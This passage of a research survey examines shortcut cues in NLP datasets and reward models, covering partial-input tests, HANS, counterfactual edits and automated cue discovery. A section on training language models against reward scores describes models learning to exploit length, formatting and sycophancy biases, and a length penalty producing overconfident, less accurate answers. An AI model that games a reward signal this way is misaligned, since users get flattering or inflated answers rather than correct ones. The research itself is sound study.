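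A reward model can learn to score the preferred answer above the rejected one without using the request. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different training examples usually contain different pairs of answers. The training penalty shrinks whenever the gap between the two scores in a pair widens, even if the model looks only at the answers.

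### Deleting or swapping the request

The standard partial-input test would train a new reward model on answers alone. The experiments below instead changed the request given to reward models that were already trained, so they test how those models behave rather than which cues the training data contain.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from mathematics problems. A language model wrote 8 or 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four benchmarks.

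| Solutions written by | Reward model | No selection | With the question | Without it | With a different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

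Without the question, the reward models still produced between 71% and 93% of the improvement they had produced with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models score solutions more on coherence than on whether they solve the problem. But a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, and an arithmetic mistake is visible without the question. The candidate solutions also all answered the same question, so the reward models rarely had to reject a good solution to a different problem.

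The models did use the question when they had one. The last column shows that most of the improvement disappeared when they were given a different question. These reward models were trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, so the results may not apply to models trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

Mao and colleagues tested a preference model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing each request with random ones from the same dataset. The gaps between the scores of the two answers stayed centred near their original values, so an answer that had scored two points more than the other typically still scored about two points more when both were paired with a random request. However, the pairs came from datasets used to train the model, so it may have memorised which answers people preferred.

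A later experiment seems to contradict this. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each answer under its own request and four random ones. In seven reward models, the answer's own request gave the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. For the six larger models, a wrong request lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

Both results can be true. Suppose two answers to the same request score 3 and 1 with that request, and 0 and −2 with an unrelated one. Each answer scores higher with the right request, but the gap between them is 2 points either way. A reward model can therefore penalise irrelevant answers heavily and still rank two relevant ones by features unrelated to the request.

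Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, provide some support for this explanation. They trained a program to reconstruct a numerical summary of the request from an answer. The reconstruction was more accurate from the original answer than from a stylistic rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases, but it was more accurate from the preferred answer than from the rejected one no more often than chance. Both answers in a pair usually address the request, so relevance seldom decides which one people prefer.

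### Splitting the score in two

Mao and colleagues treat a score as the sum of a part that depends only on the answer and a part that depends on the request as well. To find the first part for a pair of answers, they compute the score gap under many requests, giving more weight to requests that were likely to produce those answers. They then look for a number g that, when subtracted from every gap, makes each answer win half the time on average:

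average over requests of 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − g))) = 1/2

If three equally likely requests give gaps of 3, 2 and 1, then g is 2. For the request with a gap of 3, two points come from the answers alone and one from how well they fit the request.

The researchers used g to decide which pairs to train on first. If the answers alone strongly favoured the preferred one, the pair went back into the pool for later. In one test, they built a dataset in which the preferred answer was longer in 80% of pairs. A small Llama model trained on it in the ordinary way averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs from other sources, compared with 55.8% using the new method.

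On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's RewardBench score from 72% to 82%, and its score on the benchmark's harder chat questions from 50% to 59%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum may not describe every reward model, and they do not use the request-dependent part as a score by itself.

### Length, formatting, agreement and tone

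Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that the scores of an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B correlated strongly with the length of the answer, and less strongly with its tone and with sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing with whatever the user says). *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from.

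Sycophancy differs from the other cues because it partly depends on the request. A phrase like "You're absolutely right" is visible in the answer alone, but the request is needed to tell whether an answer repeats the user's opinion. A test that deletes the request would therefore miss some sycophancy.

Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, changes the training loss in two ways. It demands a slightly larger score gap when two answers are alike in length, tone and similar features, since the model cannot tell such answers apart by those features. It also penalises any correlation between scores and features across a batch of examples:

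added penalty = λ · [corr(score, feature₁)² + … + corr(score, featureₘ)²]

PRISM brought the correlations with length, tone and sycophancy close to zero. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for an earlier model from the project that assembled the training data. One weakness is its choice of features, which included GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness as well as sycophancy, even though a reward model is supposed to reward helpful answers.

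Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual edits during training. Fixed rules strip formatting, padding, tone or stock phrases from the preferred answer while trying to keep its content. The method then works in three steps:

1. Measure how much each edit changes the score gap between the two answers.
2. Average these changes and add a penalty for edits that make the rejected answer win. The result is the sensitivity s.
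3. Multiply the pair's training loss by 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger.

For example, if removing the formatting reduces a gap from 2.0 to 1.4, s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 40% of its normal weight.

The RM-Bench benchmark shows how much such methods help. Its pairs vary in style, and in the Hard pairs the style tends to favour the wrong answer.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
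| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |

DynaCF improved the Hard scores without hurting the Easy ones, but it raised the smaller model's Hard score only to chance. On RewardBench, the smaller model gained 2.3 points and the larger gained 0.6. When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, the Hard score fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. They edited only the preferred answers, and they acknowledge that an edit may remove useful content or leave part of the cue behind.

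PRISM remained below chance on the Hard pairs even though its scores hardly correlated with length, tone or sycophancy. It did not measure formatting, which may be part of the reason, since a method that penalises specific cues does not protect against others.

### When a language model trains on the scores

A shortcut in a benchmark classifier causes errors on texts where the cue is misleading, but it does not change how common those texts are. A reward model's shortcut does, because the language model learns to write whatever scores well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the outcome of this training, if it runs to its optimum:

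new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The constant β sets how strongly training discourages the language model from moving away from its earlier behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but one scores 0.1 more because of its formatting. With β = 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, the odds in favour of the formatted answer at the training optimum are exp(0.1/0.02) = exp(5), or about 148 to 1. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

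Mao and colleagues measured the effect of length. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst of a language model's answers, then trained the language model to prefer the best ones. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of GPT-4, the resulting model won 38.8% of comparisons. After a statistical correction for length, the figure fell to 30.5%, which suggests that many of the wins were due to long answers. When they used a reward model built with their own method instead, the win rate was 42.3% and the corrected rate was 40.6%.

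Penalising length directly can create a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The length penalty caused both side effects, since training without it had neither.

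A benchmark of fixed answers might have missed this, because the overconfident answers appeared only after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without strengthening another or lowering answer quality. They recommend training a language model on the corrected scores and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of its answers.

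### Answers that are better whatever the request

Some answers are worse under any plausible request, for instance because they break off in the middle or contradict themselves. Suppose 30% of the pairs in a dataset contain one such answer and the rest can't be judged without the request. A perfect judge who saw only the answers would then be right 65% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). The judge could do even better by inferring the request from the answers, as models do in choices-only tests. A score well above 50% without the request therefore doesn't prove there is a fault.

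Even length is partly a legitimate cue. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which take more words. A reward model with no preference for longer answers might undervalue thoroughness. Mao and colleagues' method postpones pairs in which one answer is merely longer, but also pairs in which one answer is plainly better for any request.

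A reward model is more clearly at fault if it keeps the same preference when a new request makes the other answer the right one. *RMGAP* (2026) tests for this with groups of four answers in different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that made that answer the best one. A reward model that ignored the request would rank the answers the same way every time, so it would put the right one first for only one request in four. In comparisons of two answers, it would be right half the time on average. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM 62.7%. Both scores are above 50%, so the models must have used the request, but they were still wrong on about a third of the items.

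A preference that reverses when an edit changes only the style is also a fault, unless the user asked for a particular style.

A reward model can also go wrong by using irrelevant details of the request. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test that changed only a demographic detail in the request and kept the answer the same. On average, the reward model scored the answer about 0.24 points higher when the request mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, and higher by about the same amount when it mentioned a man rather than a woman. A constant bonus like this cancels out in training methods that compare only answers to the same request. But the bonus for mentioning a white person was larger for answers originally written for the "white" version of the request (0.33 points) than for those written for the "Black" version (0.15). This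 difference does not cancel out, so training would encourage a language model to answer the two groups differently.

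## What a partial-input test can and cannot prove

A reward model can often pick the better of two answers without the request because one answer is plainly bad, so a high partial-input score is not always a sign of a fault. People who cite such a score may be making any of three claims:

- The dataset contains a cue, so part of the input helps to predict the label.
- A particular model that receives the full input uses the cue.
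- That model lacks the ability that the task's designers wanted to test.

A partial-input score above the majority baseline is direct evidence only that the dataset contains a cue. A model given the full input may ignore that cue, or may use it but still be able to do the task without it, so researchers have to test that model to find out what it does. A score near the baseline doesn't show that the dataset is free of cues.

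### Cues that depend on both sentences

Suppose someone puts a circle or a triangle in front of each sentence in 1,000 sentence pairs, so that the two marks match when the pair is an entailment and differ otherwise.

| Mark on the premise | Mark on the hypothesis | Label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○ | ○ | entailment | 250 |
| △ | △ | entailment | 250 |
| ○ | △ | no entailment | 250 |
| △ | ○ | no entailment | 250 |

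Half of the hypotheses with a circle belong to entailments and half do not, so the mark on the hypothesis is useless by itself. The same goes for the mark on the premise. If a is the premise's mark and b the hypothesis's, then

P(entailment | a) = P(entailment | b) = 0.5, but P(entailment | a, b) is always 0 or 1

If the sentences contain no other cues, a classifier that sees only one sentence will score 50%, however much data it trains on. But one that sees both can score 100% by comparing the marks and ignoring the words.

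Feng and colleagues designed a similar dataset with code words and SNLI's three labels, then looked for real cues of this kind in SNLI. They trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, then trained it again with the last noun of the premise added.

| Input | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Both sentences | 88.3% |

The hypothesis-only classifier got 29.9% of the examples wrong. Adding the extra noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points, which is equivalent to 15% of those "hard" examples. A Hard subset like the one Gururangan and colleagues made can therefore include examples that a model could solve with very little of the premise.

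In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The hypothesis-only classifier predicted "entailment", but when also given the noun, it correctly predicted "contradiction". The most similar training pairs included some in which children smile at a camera in the premise and cry in the hypothesis.

Feng and colleagues call such patterns artifacts because the extra noun seems useless to a person, but their other example makes this debatable. In it, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The premise mentions a toy train, so the noun is relevant, though far from enough to determine the label.

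### HANS: three rules about shared words

Shared words are a more common cue that depends on both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats part of the premise. They described three such heuristics.

| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
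| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

These rules usually work on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could handle those pairs by learning a second shortcut, based on negation.

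The researchers then built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS has only two labels, so the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "no entailment". They tested a BERT model that had trained on MultiNLI and scored 84% on its ordinary test set. Averaging its results over the templates for each heuristic gives these scores:

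| Heuristic | BERT, when the rule is right | BERT, when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 100% | 16% |

BERT was about 55% accurate overall, but it was not guessing, since a guesser would score about 50% in every cell of the table. It nearly always answered "entailment", as a model relying on shared words would. However, it was right on about half of the pairs in which a word like "if" or "unless" introduced the repeated clause, but on none of the pairs that swapped the subject and object.

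HANS is difficult for people too. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both labels, though, so they were probably not using the heuristics.

BERT's failure on HANS does not mean it was unable to learn to use word order. Earlier research found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, and it did very well on HANS after the HANS researchers added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data. Some of that success may have come from learning the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the added pairs, BERT did well on some of the omitted templates and scored 0% on others.

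### Changing the premise

HANS contains sentences that are rare in ordinary data. Srikanth and Rudinger instead started from real examples that were likely to contain cues and changed the context. They used SNLI and δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

They trained RoBERTa on each dataset, once with the full input and once with only the part most likely to contain cues (the hypothesis in SNLI and the third sentence in δ-SNLI). The partial-input models scored 70% and 65%, and the full-input models 91% and 82%. The researchers then built their test:

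1. They selected examples that either the partial-input model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly.
2. They kept the part with the likely cues and rewrote the context by hand so that a different label became correct.
3. A second person labelled each new example without seeing the intended answer.
4. They gave the new examples to the full-input RoBERTa models without any further training.

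In one SNLI example, the premise is that a girl is walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding it in a desert. A new premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara, changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction."

The SNLI half of the test has 50 examples for each possible change of label.

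| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The average is 73%, and RoBERTa scored about 75% on the 300 examples from δ-SNLI. The model must have used the context in most cases, even though its training data was full of cues. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a full-input model might be ignoring the context, but the scores don't prove that it is.

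The cues may still have affected RoBERTa. Its accuracy on the new SNLI examples was 18 points lower than on the ordinary test set, and it usually failed when a new premise changed the label from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often add a detail or a motive, and RoBERTa may have treated such additions as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. Some of the new examples may also simply be harder.

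Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test. They replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer. They measured how often models that had first predicted "entailment" or "contradiction" changed their answer.

Models trained on MultiNLI changed only 47% to 82% of these answers. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset with weaker hypothesis-only cues, changed at least 97%. Models trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, also changed at least 97%, even though partial-input models scored far above the baseline on it. The partial-input score therefore poorly predicted how much a full-input model depended on the cues.

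The number of solved examples in the prompt also matters. GPT-3 changed 93% of its answers on MultiNLI when given no examples but only 62% when given nine, although its accuracy on the ordinary data was higher with nine.

The results for MultiNLI look worse than those of Srikanth and Rudinger, but the tests differ. MultiNLI's writers always had the premise in front of them, so a wholly unrelated pair is unusual for a model trained on their work. The random swap can also be too easy. Because unrelated sentences share few words, a model that relied on shared words could score almost perfectly, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, but it would fail on HANS.

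### Moving the cue

Researchers can also move the cue without changing the right answer, as Pfungst did when he gave Hans the signal at the wrong number. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) does this with models that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step that caused the failure.

In 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, an artifact of how the dataset's creators had inserted the errors. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore found the faulty step 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

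Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, so that it continued to the end of the log.

| Model | Fall in accuracy after the cue moved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 points |
| Qwen3-8B, before training on the dataset | 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, after training (two runs) | 31 and 36 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after training (two runs) | 98 and 99 points |

The trained models had scored almost 100% on the original logs. The same cue was in the data for every model, but only those trained on the dataset's labels depended heavily on it.

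The models' new answers seldom pointed to the last step, where the reasoning now stopped. At most 8.4% of the answers that had matched the cue's old position moved to its new one. A researcher who counted only the answers that moved would have missed how much the models depended on the cue, which was clear from the drop in accuracy.

A full-input model and a partial-input classifier may get different examples right even when their scores are the same. On another set of 163 failures, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that saw only one step at a time. Each was right on 82 failures, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed, so it must have been doing something different on those 46.

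### Finding and testing cues automatically

In all these experiments, the researchers had to decide which cue or which part of the input to test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model suggest the cues:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
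2. A program runs these rules on 5,000 training examples. It keeps those that are clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in the rest.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
4. The classifier receives both versions. A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

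The program measures the association with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of the label when the cue is present by the odds when it is absent. For "never" in the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the ratio is (400/100) / (100/400) = 16.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI, and the program kept ten. The edits confirmed nine of these for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten, with the average change in BERT's probability for the label.

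| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Is", "was" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
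| "Never" or "always" in the hypothesis, "and" or "but" in the premise | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

The edits confirmed every cue for at least one model, except the cue with the highest odds ratio. It is safer to call the result for that cue unclear than to take it, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, as evidence that a model may not use a strong cue. For BERT, the average change was about as large as for several confirmed cues. The test had only 27 pairs of texts for this cue, and the researchers estimate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw.

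The three cues confirmed only for BERT are more convincing. Both models were tested on the same edits, and RoBERTa's average change was under 3 points for each of these cues. If the edits had simply weakened the contradictions, RoBERTa's change should have been larger.

### What the sentiment result means

On two sets of film reviews, the program found cues such as "excellent" and "terrible". When GPT-4o removed them, BERT's probabilities changed by an average of only 0.3 points in one set and 0.7 in the other. None of the 13 cues with enough examples to test was confirmed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect.

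That explanation doesn't fit their results for toxic comments. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" are also much of what a toxicity classifier should detect, yet removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points, more than removing any other cue did.

Redundancy is a more likely explanation. A favourable review without "excellent" usually contains other praise, and the edit had to keep the review favourable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) points out that removing information has no measurable effect if the model would have given the same answer anyway. The sentiment result therefore shows that BERT did not need those words, though it may still have used them. The test also does not show whether a cue is legitimate.

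### Training against the confirmed cues

If a model depends on a cue, training it to rely less on that cue should help where the cue is misleading. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several training methods that used their rules. The table shows the best result on HANS and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

| Test | Model | Ordinary training | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, overall accuracy | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
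| HANS, overall accuracy | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

The CivilComments figures are the lowest accuracy among 16 groups of comments, one toxic and one harmless for each of eight identities. Earlier researchers reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, whereas the new method needed no such labels.

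On the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, BERT's accuracy rose from 10% to 55% for lexical overlap, from 1% to 19% for subsequences and from 5% to 35% for constituents. The last two scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so BERT still relied on shared words.

These gains don't show that the confirmation step is essential. On CivilComments, removing the one cue that failed a stricter test for BERT raised the worst-group score from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

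### Weak points of model-written edits

An edit can leave part of the cue in place. In one example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the original hypothesis, about temples in Nepal, contains "neither" and "no one". GPT-4o replaced these words with "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepted the edit because its list of negations contains "can't" but not "cannot". Leftover negation like this would make a model seem less dependent on the cue than it is.

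Edits that change the correct label cause the opposite error. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label. Five of the six failures were among the 50 inference pairs, where an edit might soften "never" to "rarely". If 10% of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, even a perfect reader's average probability of "contradiction" could fall by up to 10 points. Several of the confirmed effects are smaller than that, but the real error is probably well under 10 points because the failures were borderline cases.

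GPT-4o also removed several cues at once when a text contained more than one, so the measured change may overstate the effect of each. Reducing the number of shared words can require rewriting much of a sentence, which may make the example harder for any reader. A control edit helps with this problem. Xu and Gao reworded the faulty step in one version of 285 logs and, as a control, reworded the step before it in another version of the same logs. Neither edit had a clear effect on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.

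The method can find only cues that can be written in one line of code, so it misses most differences in topic or style. Other methods need even more prior knowledge. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), for example, averages a model's predictions over several edited versions of a text, but its users must already know the shortcut, and its theory assumes the edits are accurate.

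### How to interpret a partial-input score

1. Compare the score with the majority baseline. If it is no higher, conclude only that this classifier found no usable cue in this part of the input. Then try the other part, and simple features of both, such as the number of shared words.
2. If the score is higher, look for the reason. List the words and features most closely associated with each label, and check whether general knowledge or a good guess at the missing part, such as the question in a multiple-choice test, could explain the result.
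3. Score the full-input model separately on the examples that the partial-input classifier got right and wrong. Success on the second group means that the model has some other source of information.
4. Change the suspected cue without changing the correct label, then change the rest of the input so that the label does change. Include control edits of similar size, and have people check a sample of the labels.
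5. Before concluding that the model lacks the intended ability, test it on examples where the cue is absent or misleading and people do well. If it fails, limit the conclusion to that model and its training data, since the same kind of model may succeed after training on better examples.

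## What the cases share: where the cues come from and why models learn them

In each case below, a model beat chance after researchers removed information that the task should require. The models differed in kind, and not all of them were trained on the reduced input, so the scores can't be used to rank the datasets.

| Task | Removed | Score without it | Chance | Main origin of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
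| Story endings | the story | 72.4% | 50% | writers' habits |
| Inference (SNLI) | the premise | 67.0% | 33% | writers' habits |
| Argument reasoning | the claim and the reason | 67.5% | 50% | writers' habits |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | the evidence | 61.7% | 33% | writers' habits |
| Real or fake news (ISOT) | all but 40 frequent words | 0.918 (macro F1) | about 0.5 | classes from different sources |
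| Film reviews (IMDB) | all but the stop words | 68.7% | 50% | how people praise and complain |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | the question | 41% | 10% | distractors made differently |
| Multiple choice (TruthfulQA, two options) | the question | 83% | 50% | distractors made differently, stored facts |
| Picking a correct solution (reward model) | the question | 32.2% | 24.8% | mistakes visible in the solution |

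### Where the cues come from

The story endings, hypotheses, warrants and false claims were all written by people to fit a label. Negation became a cue for contradiction in SNLI, for a false claim in FEVER, and for the right answer in the argument dataset. A classifier can use "not" to improve its accuracy on all three without representing what the word means.

The ISOT dataset consists of existing news articles, but the articles under each label came from different publishers, so any difference between the publishers became a cue. The newsgroup headers, the place names in translated speeches and the background noise in the Alzheimer's recordings arose in the same way. Such cues can be very strong because they may appear in nearly every example, whereas a writer's favourite word appears in only a few per cent.

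In a multiple-choice test, the right answer usually comes from a known fact, while a person or a language model has to invent the wrong ones. The resulting cue may be visible only when the options are compared, as when an answer of ordinary length stands out because the others are all shorter.

Annotators' preferences enter the training data through the labels. Online workers were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when they knew which dialect it was in, and people comparing two answers often prefer the longer one. The table omits these cases because researchers studied them mainly by changing the text or the instructions.

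The cases differ most in whether the cue is irrelevant to the task. An agency's name is irrelevant to judging what an article reports, but an insult is relevant to judging toxicity. Stored facts fall in between, because they are real knowledge but not the ability being tested. Whether a cue is relevant also depends on the classifier's purpose, as with the newsgroup headers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the water bird task were to identify the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's features would be spurious.

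### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label by itself, and they call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two labels, the condition is

P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

Gardner and colleagues accept that a company sorting film reviews should use the word "amazing" as a cue. But the link between "amazing" and praise mostly reflects how often reviewers use the word to praise a film, so a test of understanding should not be answerable from that word alone.

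Their test for a departure from this condition compares p, the share of the word's examples that have a given label, with p0, the share expected if the word were uninformative. The number of examples with the word is n:

z = (p − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Suppose a word appears in 400 examples of a task with two labels, and 60% of them have the same label. Then

z = (0.6 − 0.5) / sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4

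The share is four standard deviations above 50%. That would be strong evidence of a link for a word someone had suspected in advance, but it is weaker evidence for a word found by searching a whole vocabulary. Among the 28,000 words in SNLI, about one would reach four standard deviations by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a correction that raises the threshold to about five, which the same 60% share would reach with 625 examples.

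They also modelled how a slight bias in a writer produces such a word. Imagine that a writer thinks of sentences in which the word is equally common under both labels, but discards a fraction r of those where it appears with the "wrong" label. Among the sentences that remain, the share with the favoured label is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer discards one in three, p is 0.6. Collecting more sentences in the same way leaves p at 0.6 but reduces the effect of chance, so smaller biases become detectable.

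| Examples with the word | Smallest share that reaches z = 5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75% |
| 400 | 62.5% |
| 2,500 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% |
| 62,500 | 51% |

Very common words can therefore fail the test even though each occurrence reveals little about the label. In SNLI, where p0 is one third, the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which fits the writers' habit of adding a purpose. A ranking by PMI would put them far below "nobody", because PMI does not account for how much evidence supports a link.

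Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up such weak links by giving trained models a single word as one sentence and leaving the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words. For a model trained on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data, the difference was only 2 points for "entailment". The researchers attribute the gap between the models to the amount of data, but the models also had different architectures. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the figures may not apply to words in real sentences.

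Hiring more writers dilutes each writer's own habits but does not remove the habits they share, such as those that come from the same instructions.

### What balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing every word would leave some cues in place, and that balancing further would remove what a model needs to learn. They illustrate the first point with four training texts.

| Text | Sentiment |
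|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so none predicts the sentiment by itself. A model can still memorise the four pairs of words. It would then classify "not very good" as positive, because the text contains "very good", and would have no basis for classifying "good" alone.

Balancing pairs of words as well would mean adding each of the four texts again with the opposite label, so that "very good" would also appear as negative. There would then be nothing left to learn. In general, a dataset contains no information about the task if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is equally common under each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious links and keep the useful ones.

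They also doubt that such a point would be desirable. People rarely state the whole context, so a reader relies on default assumptions. When they were writing in 2022, a reader asked to name the president of the United States would have answered Joe Biden. If the question were about 2019, the answer would be Donald Trump, and for the first season of *The West Wing* it would be Josiah Bartlet. A dataset that made every name equally likely would discourage a model from learning the default. Similar balancing would discourage it from learning common sense, such as the expectation that someone who receives a gift will be happy.

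The objection is stronger for training data than for test data. A model can keep its default assumptions and still be evaluated on balanced test data, which measures whether it can override them when the context requires it. Gardner and colleagues wanted balanced data for testing and, more tentatively, for training.

### Why training prefers easy cues

A cue can lower the training penalty a good deal by itself. In the invented dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs, a classifier that always gives both labels 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. Suppose it learns only that a contradiction is 80% likely when "never" is present and 20% likely when it is absent. The average penalty falls to

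0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.50

and the classifier has made no use of the first sentence.

The model could reduce the penalty further by comparing the sentences, since the 200 pairs where the cue misleads now account for almost two-thirds of the total. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a large model may memorise these exceptions instead.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied the preference for easy features on artificial data, where they could define "easy" exactly. Each example was a list of numbers. One number was a simple feature, since a single cut-off separated the two labels with 95% accuracy. Each of the others was a complex feature that predicted the label perfectly, but a classifier needed six cut-offs to use it because its values fell into seven bands that alternated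 between the labels.

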